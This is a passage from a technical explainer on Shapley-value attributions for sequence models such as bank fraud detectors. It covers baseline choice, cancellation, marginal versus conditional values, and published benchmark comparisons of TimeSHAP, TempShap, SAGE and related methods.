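Splitting or realigning the sequences can recover effects that averaging hides, but only if the local explanations contain them. An input's attribution can be zero for every account even though the score depends on it. It can also be far from zero even though removing the input would not change any real account's score. Both problems arise because a Shapley calculation runs the model on combinations of real and baseline values, many of which never occur in the data.

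### What counts as zero depends on the baseline

An input that equals its baseline value gets zero whether or not the model uses it, as happened with the two constant features that Bento and colleagues found. If the baseline age is 44, a 44-year-old client gets zero for age even if the model adds 0.005 to the score for every year of age.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues give the general formula for a linear model in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020):

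φ(i) = β(i) × [x(i) − μ(i)]

Here β(i) is the feature's weight in the model, x(i) is its value and μ(i) is its average, which serves as the baseline. The attribution is zero if either the weight or the feature's distance from the baseline is zero. In a summary, the mean absolute attribution is the size of the weight times the average distance from the baseline, so a feature that stays close to its baseline in the explained accounts ranks low even if its weight is large.

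In other models, the ranking can change completely with the baseline. In the invented transfer from the first section, a client of 71 moves 2,400 euros two minutes after the previous event. Suppose a model looks only at this event and adds 0.30 if any money moves, 0.005 per year of age, and 0.20 if the previous event was less than ten minutes ago. The score is 0.855. In the training data, 80% of events move no money and 20% follow another event within ten minutes. The average amount is 50 euros, the average age is 44, and the average time since the previous event is 600 minutes.

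| Feature | Baseline: average event | Baseline: all zeros | Baseline: sample of real events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Client age | 0.135 | 0.355 | 0.135 |
| Minutes since previous event | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.335 | 0.655 | 0.535 |

Each baseline ranks a different feature highest. The average event moves 50 euros, so the model treats it as a transfer, and the amount gets a value of zero. If the model scored only transfers, as Feedzai's did, the amount would get a value of zero in every account and disappear from the summary by feature.

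An event of zeros describes a newborn client whose previous event was zero minutes ago. Age therefore gets credit for all 71 years, and the short gap gets none. Many models receive standardised inputs, from which the software has subtracted each feature's average. A zero then equals the average, so the analyst needs to know whether the zeros go in before or after standardisation.

With a sample of real events, the analyst replaces a switched-off value with one from a randomly chosen event and averages the score over many draws. The amount gets 0.24 because four in five of the drawn events move no money. Sampling real events avoids artificial values such as a fifth of a transfer, but with 100 draws, each explanation would need 3.2 million model runs instead of 32,000. For sequences, the analyst should draw histories from other accounts and cut them to the same length.

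Zhao and colleagues tried a similar change of baseline on nine combinations of dataset and forecasting model, each with 24 past time steps. Replacing the averages with randomly drawn values left the top feature the same in all nine. The average lag, weighted by attribution size, changed by at most 1.4 steps (median 0.3). However, the nine average lags all lay between 11.4 and 14.3, close to the 11.5 that a flat profile would have given, so this measure was unlikely to change much. The inputs were also quantities such as temperatures and exchange rates, whose averages are ordinary values. Fraud models could well be more sensitive to the baseline, because the average of a login and a transfer is not an ordinary event.

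### Zero in every account

An input can also get zero when it differs from the baseline and the model depends on it. Many scientists average absolute SHAP values (Shapley values computed for a model's inputs) over a dataset, and some discard the features with small averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this is unsafe even when a feature's SHAP value is exactly zero for every input that can occur.

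A model with two features is enough to see why. Its baseline is (0, 0), and only two inputs occur in the data.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score | Occurs in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no, baseline |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | -0.9 | no |
| 2 | 0 | -0.1 | no |

To explain the input (1, 1), we switch on the features in both orders. Switching on feature 1 first takes the score from 0 to -0.9, and switching it on second takes the score from 0 to 0.9, so its average change is zero. For the input (2, 1), feature 1 changes the score by -0.1 and 0.1, which also average to zero. Feature 2 is therefore credited with the whole score both times, 0.9 and then 0.1, even though only feature 1 differs between the two inputs and so accounts for the entire drop.

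In the feature-wise summary, feature 1 would have a signed mean of zero, a mean absolute attribution of zero and no spread. Splitting the accounts into groups would not help, because the positive and negative effects cancel within each account's calculation. The analyst could notice the problem by using an estimator that switches inputs on in random orders and keeping each individual change in the model's output. For feature 1, these changes would be as large as 0.9 in both directions.

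The cancellation comes from the model's scores at (1, 0) and (2, 0), where no real input falls. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built larger examples, including one in which the real inputs form a ring. Because Shapley values are weighted sums of the model's scores, the researchers could use linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find scores that depended on feature 1 as much as possible while giving it zero attribution at every point on the ring. When they also required zero attribution everywhere on the surrounding grid, the search found no model that depended on feature 1.

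A trained model is unlikely to produce an exact cancellation in every account by accident, but partial cancellation that pushes a feature below a plotting cut-off is more plausible. Someone could also arrange cancellation on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and colleagues that used scores on unrealistic inputs to make an unfair algorithm look fair. A bank that audits a model from an outside supplier should therefore be wary of a zero for client age.

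### When a zero is safe

The remedy is to check attributions across the extended support, which contains every combination of the feature values found in the data, even combinations that no client has. For example, if client ages of 20 and 80 and amounts of 5 and 5,000 euros all occur, it contains all four pairs of age and amount. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature has no effect on the score anywhere in the extended support if and only if its attribution is zero everywhere in it.

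The proof writes the Shapley value of feature i as the difference between a weighted average of scores with the feature on and the same average with the feature off. The average with the feature off cannot depend on the feature's value. If the attribution is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal everywhere, so the average with the feature on can't depend on its value either. The difficult step is to show that this average is enough to reconstruct the model. It follows that the model ignores the feature.

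For attributions that are small but not zero, they prove a bound. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1, there are d features, and the mean absolute attribution of feature i over the extended support is at most ε. Then some function that ignores feature i has a mean squared difference from the model of less than

d² × ε

This guarantee is weak for models with many features. A function that always returns 0.5 never differs from a score by more than 0.5, so its mean squared difference is at most 0.25. The bound is therefore informative only if it is below 0.25. For the Feedzai model, which has at least 43 features, ε would have to be below 0.25/43², or about 0.00014. The cut-off in the Feedzai feature plot was 0.01, roughly 70 times higher, so the theorem does not show that most features below the cut-off are unimportant, although they may well be.

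In practice, the analyst samples the extended support by putting the data in a table with one row per case and shuffling every column independently, so that each row combines values from different cases. The analyst then runs KernelSHAP to explain the shuffled rows, using the same rows as the source of replacement values, and averages the absolute attributions. A version of the bound, with an added term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP's output even if that output is a poor estimate of the true Shapley values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say there are better ways to select features, and intend the procedure for people who use SHAP for this anyway.

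Shuffling changes nothing in the two-feature example because feature 2 is 1 in both real inputs. The shuffled rows are still (1, 1) and (2, 1), and feature 1 still gets zero in each. The theorems assume that replacement values come from the data, but this baseline contains zeros, which never occur there. If the analyst draws the replacements from the two real inputs instead, the base score becomes 0.5 and feature 1 gets 0.4 for (1, 1) and -0.4 for (2, 1), so the dependence shows up even without shuffling.

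TimeSHAP's averaged baseline breaks the same assumption. If one event in ten comes from a new device, the average of that yes-or-no feature is 0.1, a value that no event has. An analyst who wants to keep a single baseline could explain some inputs that mix real and baseline values. In the example, feature 1 gets an attribution of -0.9 for the input (1, 0), which reveals the dependence.

### Shuffling sequences

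Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote their procedure for ordinary tables. With sequences, the analyst has to decide what to shuffle, and the choice should match the units of the explanation. For feature attributions, one account would receive the complete amount history of a second, the device history of a third and the age of a fourth. For event attributions, whole events would move between accounts but keep their positions, so the event at t = -3 in one account would go to t = -3 in another. For cell attributions, every value would move separately.

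All three kinds of shuffling need sequences of equal length. The analyst could cut every history to its last 20 events, or shuffle only among accounts with histories of similar length and trim those to match. Shuffled histories would also contain impossible combinations, such as a login with a transfer amount, or a client who is 25 at one event and 71 at the next. Many of these histories would no longer raise an alarm. A summary of shuffled accounts therefore measures something different from the Feedzai plots, which describe real alarms, and should not replace them. It is useful as a separate check before someone removes a feature or declares it irrelevant.

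A swap test is simpler and avoids cancellation. The analyst replaces one feature's history in an account with that feature's history from another real account, runs the model, and records how far the score moves. In the two-feature example, changing feature 1 from 1 to 2 moves the score by 0.8. If 1,000 random swaps never change the score, probably fewer than 0.3% of such swaps would change it. Swapping between similar accounts keeps most of the altered accounts realistic but makes the changes smaller.

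### Credit for an earlier event

Conversely, a high attribution may not mean that the model relies on an input, especially in sequences, where neighbouring events often contain much of the same information. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (preprint, July 2026) argues that common explanation methods cannot handle such autocorrelation, the dependence of a series on its own earlier values. It tests these methods on three models that predict the next value in a series, where x₁ is an earlier value and x₂ a later one.

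| Model | Formula | Correct attribution to x₁ | KernelSHAP | TimeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later value only | βx₂ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both values | βx₂ + γx₁ | above 0 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Later value plus a discrepancy | βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

In the data for the later-value and both-values models, x₂ equals δx₁ plus random noise. For the discrepancy model, x₂ equals δx₁ exactly, so the term in brackets is always zero and the model gives the same scores as the one that uses only the later value.

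The preprint uses two conditions to define a correct attribution. "On-manifold evaluation" requires identical attributions for two models that agree on all inputs in the data support. "Conditional separation" requires an attribution of zero for any input that is independent of the model's output given the other inputs. Both conditions require zero for x₁ in the discrepancy model, but TimeSHAP gives it 0.11.

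The linear formula explains the 0.11. The weight of x₁ is γ in the both-values model and −γδ in the discrepancy model, so the size of the attribution should change by a factor of δ. It roughly halves under both SHAP methods, which fits a δ of about 0.5. TimeSHAP combines a real x₁ with a baseline x₂, which creates a nonzero discrepancy that never occurs in the data, and the attribution measures the model's response to it.

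The results for other methods show no clear alternative. FIT, which replaces missing values with plausible ones, and its extension WinIT gave x₁ zero in all three models. This is correct for the later-value and discrepancy models but wrong for the both-values model, where x₁ has a real effect. Dynamask, which learns which parts of a series it can blur without changing the prediction, gave 0.01 in the both-values model and 0.00 in the other two, and the preprint counts all three as correct. The preprint counts a 0.01 from another method, TS-MULE, in the later-value model as an error, so these verdicts depend on differences of 0.01. It leaves open how to construct a method that meets both conditions.

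### Does the argument hold?

Part of the preprint's case against SHAP contradicts its own table. The preprint includes a theorem that SHAP is unfaithful in general, with a proof sketch based on the later-value model. According to the sketch, both marginal and conditional SHAP give credit to x₁ because x₁ affects x₂, but in the table KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP give x₁ a value of 0.00.

Marginal Shapley values replace a switched-off input without regard to the inputs still on, and TimeSHAP's fixed baseline is a version of this. Conditional Shapley values replace it with values that are likely given the inputs still on. Suppose β is 1, δ is 0.5, x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1, with averages of zero. The later-value model returns x₂, so its score is 1.

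In the marginal calculation, switching x₁ on never changes the score because the formula does not contain x₁, so its attribution is zero, as the table shows. In the conditional calculation, switching x₁ on first raises the expected x₂ from 0 to 1, which raises the expected score. Switching x₁ on second adds nothing, so its attribution is 0.5. The proof sketch therefore holds only for conditional values. The preprint's appendix has the same problem, because its formula measures how much knowing x₁ shifts the expected score, a conditional quantity that TimeSHAP does not calculate.

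The discrepancy model is a better objection to TimeSHAP, but the two conditions have a problem there too. When x₂ is exactly half of x₁, knowing either value gives the other, so conditional separation requires both to get zero attribution. Two zeros can't add up to the difference between a score of 1 and a base score of 0, so no method whose attributions add up to that difference can satisfy conditional separation on such data.

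Models that agree on this data can still have different attributions, as in the three examples here. The input is again x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and all three models give it a score of 1. The last column gives each model's score if the usual relationship breaks and x₂ falls to 0.

| Model | Marginal values for x₁ and x₂ | Conditional values for x₁ and x₂ | Score for x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
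| x₂ + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5x₁) | -0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | -0.5 |
| 0.5x₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

Under on-manifold evaluation, all three models must have the same attributions. Conditional values meet this requirement, but they do not give x₁ the zero that is correct according to the preprint. Because the attributions must match, if x₁ must get zero in the model that uses only x₂, it must also get zero in the model that uses only x₁. Scores on real data cannot show which of the two inputs the model uses.

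Inputs in event data are often closely, though rarely exactly, related. For example, a bank may record the number of days since the last settings change as a feature of every event. If a model uses that number at t = 0, a settings change at t = -4 could raise the score and still get almost no attribution in the event-wise summary, because replacing the old event leaves the number at t = 0 unchanged. The plot shows where the model uses the information, which may be later than the event that produced it. To find out what effect the settings change had, an investigator would have to remove it from the history and recalculate the features of all later events.

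### Should explanations stay within the data?

The preprint's conditions are part of an older dispute over marginal and conditional Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but in practice approximated them with marginal ones. Critics of this approximation want explanations to depend only on realistic inputs. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output on implausible combinations of feature values has little practical relevance and can make explanations misleading when features are strongly dependent.

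The strongest evidence for this view is that marginal values can depend heavily on how a model behaves where it has no data. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, analysed a model with a normally distributed feature X₁ and a second feature X₂ that is 1 when X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. The score is a constant plus β₁X₁ + β₁₂X₁X₂, so its slope changes at X₁ = 0. A parametric model extends each straight line into the impossible region, where X₁ is negative and X₂ is 1, or X₁ is positive and X₂ is 0. A decision tree that splits on X₂ first extends each line horizontally.

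If there is no constant, β₁ is 1 and β₁₂ is 2, both models give a score of -1 when X₁ is -1. Rozenfeld's formulas produce these attributions.

| Model | Attribution to X₁ | Attribution to X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines continue | -1.90 | 0.10 |
| Lines become horizontal | -0.95 | -0.85 |

In one model, X₂ has a slight positive effect, and in the other a large negative one, although the two models agree on every input that can occur. A different tree could produce the same scores without using X₂, and X₂ would then get a value of zero. A bank that retrains its fraud model every month could see a feature's bar rise or fall for this reason, with no change in how the model scores real accounts.

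Defenders of marginal values reply that the values should explain the model, including which inputs it uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal value was zero, but its conditional value was nonzero because it is correlated with features the model uses. A reviewer who read the conditional plot would conclude that the model relied on a variable it never received.

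Rozenfeld also favours marginal values in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024). He argues that the marginal and conditional methods make different hidden assumptions about missing causal information, and that the conditional method's assumptions are unsound. A client's age may help predict their location, but that does not mean that age affects the score through location.

Chen and colleagues also tested the two kinds of Shapley value on loan applications. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. But the model was a logistic regression, in which a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in log odds from setting that feature to its average. The marginal ranking was therefore almost certain to do better, so the result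 is weaker support for marginal values than it seems.

Their experiment on gene activity favoured conditional values. They used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They predicted the response with a lasso model, which tends to pick one feature from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes at every position in the list because it also assigned importance to correlated genes that the model had not selected.

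Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the question. Marginal values suit a reviewer who wants to know what a particular model does, while conditional values suit a scientist who uses a model to learn about the world. Both can be useful in a bias review. A marginal value for client age shows whether the model uses the age feature. If the model doesn't have that feature, a conditional value for age could show whether other features act as a substitute, though Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could also find this.

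### Compromises and changing data

Conditional values for sequences require an estimate of what the missing events would probably have been, and a bad estimate adds errors. Zhao and colleagues used a Gaussian model to fill in deleted values in their forecasting data. In 22 of 72 checks on the oil-temperature series, its estimates were worse than the plain averages. Account histories would probably be harder to fill in because they mix event types and have irregular gaps.

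They also found that the choice of replacement values can reverse the result of a test that deletes inputs in order of attribution and measures how quickly the forecasts get worse. When they replaced deleted values with averages, their Shapley ranking beat PAX-TS, a simpler method based on small local changes, in 24 of 27 runs. When they used conditional estimates instead, it beat PAX-TS in only 3. They had computed the Shapley ranking with averages as the baseline, so it may have been better suited to the test that also used averages.

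Rozenfeld proposes a compromise that keeps marginal averaging but draws replacement values from similar cases. He tried it on about 680,000 French motor insurance policies, whose features include the driver's age and a "bonus-malus" rating that has a reference level of 100 and changes with the driver's record. Most drivers over 35 have ratings near 50, but those aged 18 to 23 tend to be near 100, because the rating takes time to change. An ordinary marginal calculation therefore runs the model on many 19-year-olds with a rating of 50, although hardly any such drivers exist. Drawing replacements only from drivers of the same age changed the attributions for the rating considerably, raising them for older drivers and lowering them for younger ones. The attributions for most other features stayed about the same.

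Age gets zero in this calculation because every replacement has the same age. Rozenfeld restores its contribution by crediting age with the differences in base score between age groups, assuming that age influences the rating and not the reverse. An analyst of a fraud model could similarly replace an account's events with those of accounts that have the same event types in the same order. This would avoid fractional event types, such as a fifth of a transfer, but it would also hide the effect of event type unless the analyst added it back in the same way.

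Staying within the data has another drawback when the data are likely to change. Fraud data change often, because thieves adapt to the bank's defences. In the earlier table, the three models that agree on today's inputs return 0, -0.5 and 1 when the usual relationship between x₁ and x₂ breaks. Their marginal values differ, but their conditional values are identical and so don't reveal this disagreement. The preprint defines its conditions relative to a fixed distribution of inputs and leaves open whether its explanations would still hold if that distribution changed.

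However, marginal values average over artificial mixtures of inputs that thieves are unlikely to produce, so they can't be used to predict how a model will behave after a particular change. If a bank expects thieves to start waiting a week between the settings change and the transfer, its analysts can edit that gap in a few hundred real cases of fraud, update the features that depend on it, and count how many the model still flags.

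## How well do the summaries, and their readers, do in tests?

Nobody knows for certain which events a real fraud model relies on, so nobody can check its plots against a correct answer. Researchers instead plant a signal in artificial data, choose a model small enough to solve exactly, or delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. TempShap, by Zhao and colleagues, has the most detailed tests of this kind, but it explains something slightly different from TimeSHAP.

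### Explaining the score or the error

TimeSHAP divides a model's score among its inputs, whereas TempShap divides the accuracy of a forecast. For each combination of cells, TempShap runs the model and replaces the score with the negative squared error between the forecast and the actual outcome. A cell gets a positive value if it makes the forecast more accurate and a negative value if it makes the forecast less accurate.

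The error-based approach comes from SAGE, a method for whole datasets that Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) proposed in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. SAGE measures how much a model reduces error compared with always returning its average prediction, and divides that reduction among the features using Shapley values.

The two approaches can disagree completely. Suppose a model starts every account at a score of 0.3, then adds 0.1 if the account number is odd and subtracts 0.1 if it is even. If 30% of both odd and even accounts are fraudulent, the account number doesn't help predict fraud.

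| Account | Share of accounts | Attribution of the score | Attribution of the error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, odd number | 15% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Fraud, even number | 15% | -0.10 | -0.15 |
| Legitimate, odd number | 35% | 0.10 | -0.07 |
| Legitimate, even number | 35% | -0.10 | 0.05 |

The mean absolute attribution of the score is 0.10, which correctly shows that the account number moves scores. The signed mean in the last column, which is the value SAGE would report, is -0.01, and it correctly shows that the account number makes the scores slightly worse.

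TempShap's profile by input lag averages the absolute values of the error attributions at each past time step, which gives 0.084 in this example. The profile therefore shows where the model's inputs affect its accuracy but not whether they improve or reduce it, so a harmful input can look as important as a useful one.

For a reviewer who wants to know why clients receive alarms, attributing the score is better than attributing the error. Clients with odd account numbers get higher scores whether or not that feature improves accuracy. Error attributions also need the true outcome, which a bank may learn months later or never. They are still a useful second check, because they can show that a feature with large score attributions harms clients without reducing error. That alone does not settle whether to remove the feature. Sarpong and Commey caution that a global Shapley score is not automatically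 a criterion for selecting features, and cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen.

Explaining the forecast instead of its error made little difference in the forecasting models that Zhao and colleagues studied. The average lag moved by at most 0.3 time steps, and the top feature changed in only one of nine cases. Their test results may therefore be relevant to score-based summaries too.

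### Signals planted at known times

In the first test, Zhao and colleagues generated series with 8 features and 24 time steps. Only two features helped predict the target, one at steps 8 to 11 and the other at steps 16 to 19. They trained an LSTM on 12,000 of these series and computed the lag profile of each feature. The average lags should have been 9.5 and 17.5, and TempShap's were 9.7 and 17.0. A version that used TimeSHAP's cells and a different sampling method gave 9.7 and 16.9. Both methods ranked the two useful features first and second.

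A second test used slightly shorter signals, centred on steps 9 and 17, and included methods by other researchers.

| Method | First signal (true average 9) | Second signal (true average 17) |
|---|---|---|
| TempShap | 9.4 | 16.4 |
| PAX-TS | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | 13.0 | 11.5 |

GroupSegment-SHAP, which explains blocks of related features, put the earlier signal after the later one. Its blocks could not separate the two features in this data. PAX-TS, which does not use Shapley values, did almost as well as TempShap.

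These results are encouraging for summaries by position, but the test suits such summaries unusually well. Every series had its signals at the same steps, so averaging by step lost nothing. The settings changes in the earlier example would be harder to find because they came at different positions. The series also had a fixed length and no event types. The version with TimeSHAP's cells explained errors without pruning or a separate event calculation, so it did not test Bento and colleagues' event plot.

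Zhao and colleagues also checked the sampling on a case they built with only 2 features and 6 steps. Its 12 cells have 4,096 combinations, few enough to evaluate them all. The signal was at steps 2 and 3, and both the exact calculation and TempShap's estimate gave an average lag of 2.54. The average lag is a weak check, though, because equal signals at steps 0 and 5 would have the same average as equal signals at steps 2 and 3. The two rankings of the cells agreed less closely, with a Kendall correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order, but most cells had attributions near zero, so their order hardly matters.

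For a linear forecaster, the previous section's formula gives the exact attributions on real data as well. TempShap's estimates matched the formula on all three datasets. This mainly confirms that the software works, because with a linear model the order in which the cells are switched on doesn't change the answer.

### A test of whole-model summaries

Sood and Craven tested summaries of whole models more directly. They created 100 artificial datasets, each with a model whose workings they knew. Each model had 10 features, 5 of them relevant, and each feature had 20 time steps. They compared their method, TIME, with several others, including SAGE and an aggregate of local explanations from LIME.

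| Method | Relevant features found | Irrelevant share of features reported |
|---|---|---|
| TIME | 93% | 4% |
| Shuffling single time steps | 84% | 16% |
| SAGE, replacements drawn from the data | 81% | 19% |
| SAGE, averages as replacements | 76% | 24% |
| LIME, aggregated | 71% | 29% |
| SAGE, zeros as replacements | 66% | 34% |

Every method except TIME reported its top five features, so random guessing would find 50% of the relevant ones. Aggregated local explanations did better than guessing but got more than one feature in four wrong. Changing only the replacement values shifted SAGE's result by 15 percentage points, about as much as switching between methods.

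TIME had an advantage in this test because it looks for a single stretch of time per feature, and the artificial models used exactly one for each relevant feature. The other methods treated each of the 200 combinations of feature and time step as a separate input. Sood and Craven wanted to include TimeSHAP but could find no public code for it. The TimeSHAP package is now public, as is Sood and Craven's code for generating the data and models, so an analyst could add TimeSHAP to the comparison.

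They also ran a test on the intensive-care model described earlier, which has no answer key. They kept only the features and time steps that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The original model's AUROC was 0.838. After retraining, it was 0.835 with TIME's selection, 0.840 with the selection from SAGE using averages, and 0.784 with LIME's, which was worse than the average of 0.801 for random selections. The high result for random selections suggests that the data contained much duplicate information, which makes retraining a weak test of what the original model used.

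### Do recent inputs matter most?

In the Feedzai plot, most of the attribution was in the last five events, but Zhao and colleagues found no general tendency for recurrent models to favour recent inputs, or to favour them more than other designs do. In the table, step 0 is the oldest and step 23 the latest, so a higher average means more emphasis on recent data.

| Data | LSTM | Transformer | Linear model |
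|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 12.5 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Oil temperature | 12.6 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Exchange rates | 14.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

The LSTM has the most recent average on two datasets and the Transformer on the third. Each figure comes from a single training run, and most profiles are nearly flat, so small differences mean little. The one large difference, on exchange rates, depends on the replacement values. When Zhao and colleagues filled in missing cells with estimates based on the remaining ones, the LSTM's average fell 3.0 steps to 11.3, below the other two models' averages.

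In other data, recent inputs do have much more influence than older ones. In the intensive-care model, the stretches that Sood and Craven found to be important were almost always late in the patient's record, which makes sense for predicting death. *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (Cheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model that recognises human activities from body sensors. The latest half of the series had most of the influence, and it was long enough to contain a typical cycle of movement. How far back the influential inputs lie seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the model's design, so a reviewer should consider the task before treating an event plot concentrated at t = 0 as normal or a flat one as a fault.

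### The right time but the wrong feature

An earlier benchmark gives a reason to trust attributions by time more than attributions by feature. In 2020, Ismail and colleagues generated 70 datasets, each with 50 features and 50 time steps, and reported results only for models with accuracy above 95%. The explanation methods often found the informative time steps, but within those steps they marked almost every feature as important, including pure noise features.

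This mistake would barely affect a summary by time, but would give noise features some of the credit in a summary by feature. Ismail and colleagues proposed a two-stage correction. It first masks each whole time step and measures how much the explanation changes. Where the change is large, it then masks one feature at a time and multiplies the two results. This improved the explanations considerably. TimeSHAP also evaluates whole events separately from features, but its feature calculation covers the entire history, so the benchmark does not show whether it makes the same mistake.

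Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, later examined methods based on gradients and on altered inputs, and concluded that these explanations, too, were flawed in both consistency and robustness. Tests with planted signals have become easier to run. Each study used to have to write its own code, but *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a Python package that adds a known pattern to a background series, records its position, and scores explanations by how well they find it.

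### When either of two inputs is enough

Many tests rank inputs by how much the output changes when each is removed on its own. This fails when inputs can substitute for each other. For example, a model might return 1 if an account has a new device, a new location or both, and 0 otherwise. For an account with both, removing either one leaves the score at 1 because the other is still there. The test therefore gives each input an importance of 0, even though the model uses both.

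Shapley values avoid this because they also include what each input adds when the other is off. The device raises the score from 0 to 1 if it comes on first and adds nothing if it comes on second, which averages to a Shapley value of 1/2. The location's value is also 1/2.

Covert and colleagues describe the same problem in studies that retrain a model without one feature at a time. If two features are perfectly correlated, a model retrained without one can use the other, so both look unimportant.

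Zhao and colleagues measured the effect using a model that received two noisy copies of the one hidden signal driving the target. They compared the credit each method assigned to the two copies with the increase in error from removing both.

| Correlation between the copies | TempShap | One-at-a-time removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% ± 8 | 50% ± 3 |
| 0.80 | 109% ± 10 | 42% ± 8 |
| 0.20 | 72% ± 47 | 84% ± 32 |

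When two copies are highly correlated, removing them one at a time misses about half of the pair's value. A simple model shows why the figure could be half. If the forecast is the average of two identical copies with value z, and the baseline is 0, removing both produces a squared error of z². Removing one halves the forecast and produces a squared error of z²/4, so the two single removals add up to z²/2, or half the error from removing both. When the copies share little information, removing them separately and removing them together give similar results, within the large margins of error.

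Shapley values do not always solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with whole features as the units, an exact Shapley calculation gave the pair 347% ± 124 of its joint value. It also divided the credit unevenly between the copies, and the split changed from run to run. Removing the whole history of one copy while keeping the other creates a series unlike anything in the training data, and the model's errors on such a series can be very large.

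TimeSHAP's feature plot also switches whole histories on and off. It divides a score that, in a fraud model, usually has to stay between 0 and 1, so its errors can't grow in the same way. But the split between closely related features, such as several that describe the same IP address, could still be unstable. An analyst can check this by retraining the model with different random seeds and comparing the plots, or by treating the related features as one unit.

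### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

In the deletion test from the previous section, a ranking scores better if deleting cells in its order makes performance fall quickly. Zhao and colleagues averaged the attributions over 24 series, ranked the cells, and then deleted them in steps of 10% from 24 other series. Because the ranking was applied to new series, this tested a summary and not just local explanations.

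Their deletion score gives more weight to early falls in performance. A ranking scores 1 if the first deletion step removes all of the model's advantage, and about 0.45 if the advantage falls evenly over ten steps. The score can exceed 1 if the forecasts are worse partway through than with every cell deleted.

| Data, with an LSTM | TempShap, signs kept | TempShap, signs dropped | One-at-a-time removal | PAX-TS |
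|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Oil temperature | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Exchange rates | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

TempShap's signed ranking beat one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 runs. The ranking by absolute value, which is closer to what the lag profile shows, beat PAX-TS in only 14 of the 27, about as often as expected by chance.

Performance falls further with the signed ranking because it deletes the helpful cells first and leaves in the harmful ones, which push the model towards wrong predictions. This effect is real, but it does not mean the ranking better describes which cells matter overall.

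The result also depends on how the test replaces removed values. TempShap lost its lead over PAX-TS, as described earlier, when the test used conditional estimates instead of averages. Zhao and colleagues found that in that version TempShap's signed ranking beat one-at-a-time removal in only 11 of 27 runs, and the ranking by absolute value had the highest median score of all. An analyst could therefore support either signed or absolute averages by reporting only one version of the test.

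Nayebi and colleagues compared their own method, WindowSHAP, with TimeSHAP and KernelSHAP on three medical datasets, using 50 test sequences from each. In the first test, they replaced each top-ranked reading with the maximum of its series minus that reading. In the second, they replaced whole stretches with the average. On detailed recordings from patients with brain injuries, changing the readings WindowSHAP ranked highest raised the model's error more than twice as much as changing those the other methods ranked highest. On hospital records of brain injuries, WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP were about equal, and both beat KernelSHAP. On intensive-care data, TimeSHAP did worse, and KernelSHAP was slightly ahead of the others in the second test.

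They suggest that TimeSHAP did worse on two of the datasets because it groups early time steps. That is plausible, but they had also changed TimeSHAP to return a value for every cell, by spreading each shared attribution evenly over its cells. The first test has a flaw too. In a series with a maximum of 120, a heart rate of 110 becomes 10, while one of 60 stays at 60. A method that tends to pick high readings will therefore cause bigger changes, even if the model relies just as much on readings in the middle.

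Ismail and colleagues ran deletion tests on artificial data, where they could replace deleted values with new ones from the correct distribution, so unrealistic inputs could not explain the loss of accuracy. Even so, the methods that made accuracy fall fastest mostly had the lowest precision and recall against the planted signals. An explanation can score well in a deletion test by finding a few decisive inputs, even if it misses the rest. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) compares scores from altered inputs with the known answer for the same artificial series, a sensible check before relying on such scores alone.

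### What a faithfulness score measures

Cheng and colleagues report the most direct numerical score for TimeSHAP. They compared it on four datasets with their own system, ShapTST, a Transformer that avoids repeated model runs because it is trained to output Shapley values along with its predictions.

| Dataset | TimeSHAP | ShapTST |
|---|---|---|
| Human activity | 0.650 | 0.688 |
| Eye state from brain recordings | 0.378 | 0.369 |
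| Gas sensors | 0.889 | 0.890 |
| Maintenance of a hydraulic system | 0.937 | 0.935 |

Cheng and colleagues take the score, called faithfulness, from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020). To compute it for one input, the analyst repeatedly picks a fixed number of features at random and sets them to the baseline. The score is the correlation, across these picks, between the sum of the features' attributions and the resulting fall in the model's output. A value of 1 means that larger sums always go with proportionally larger falls.

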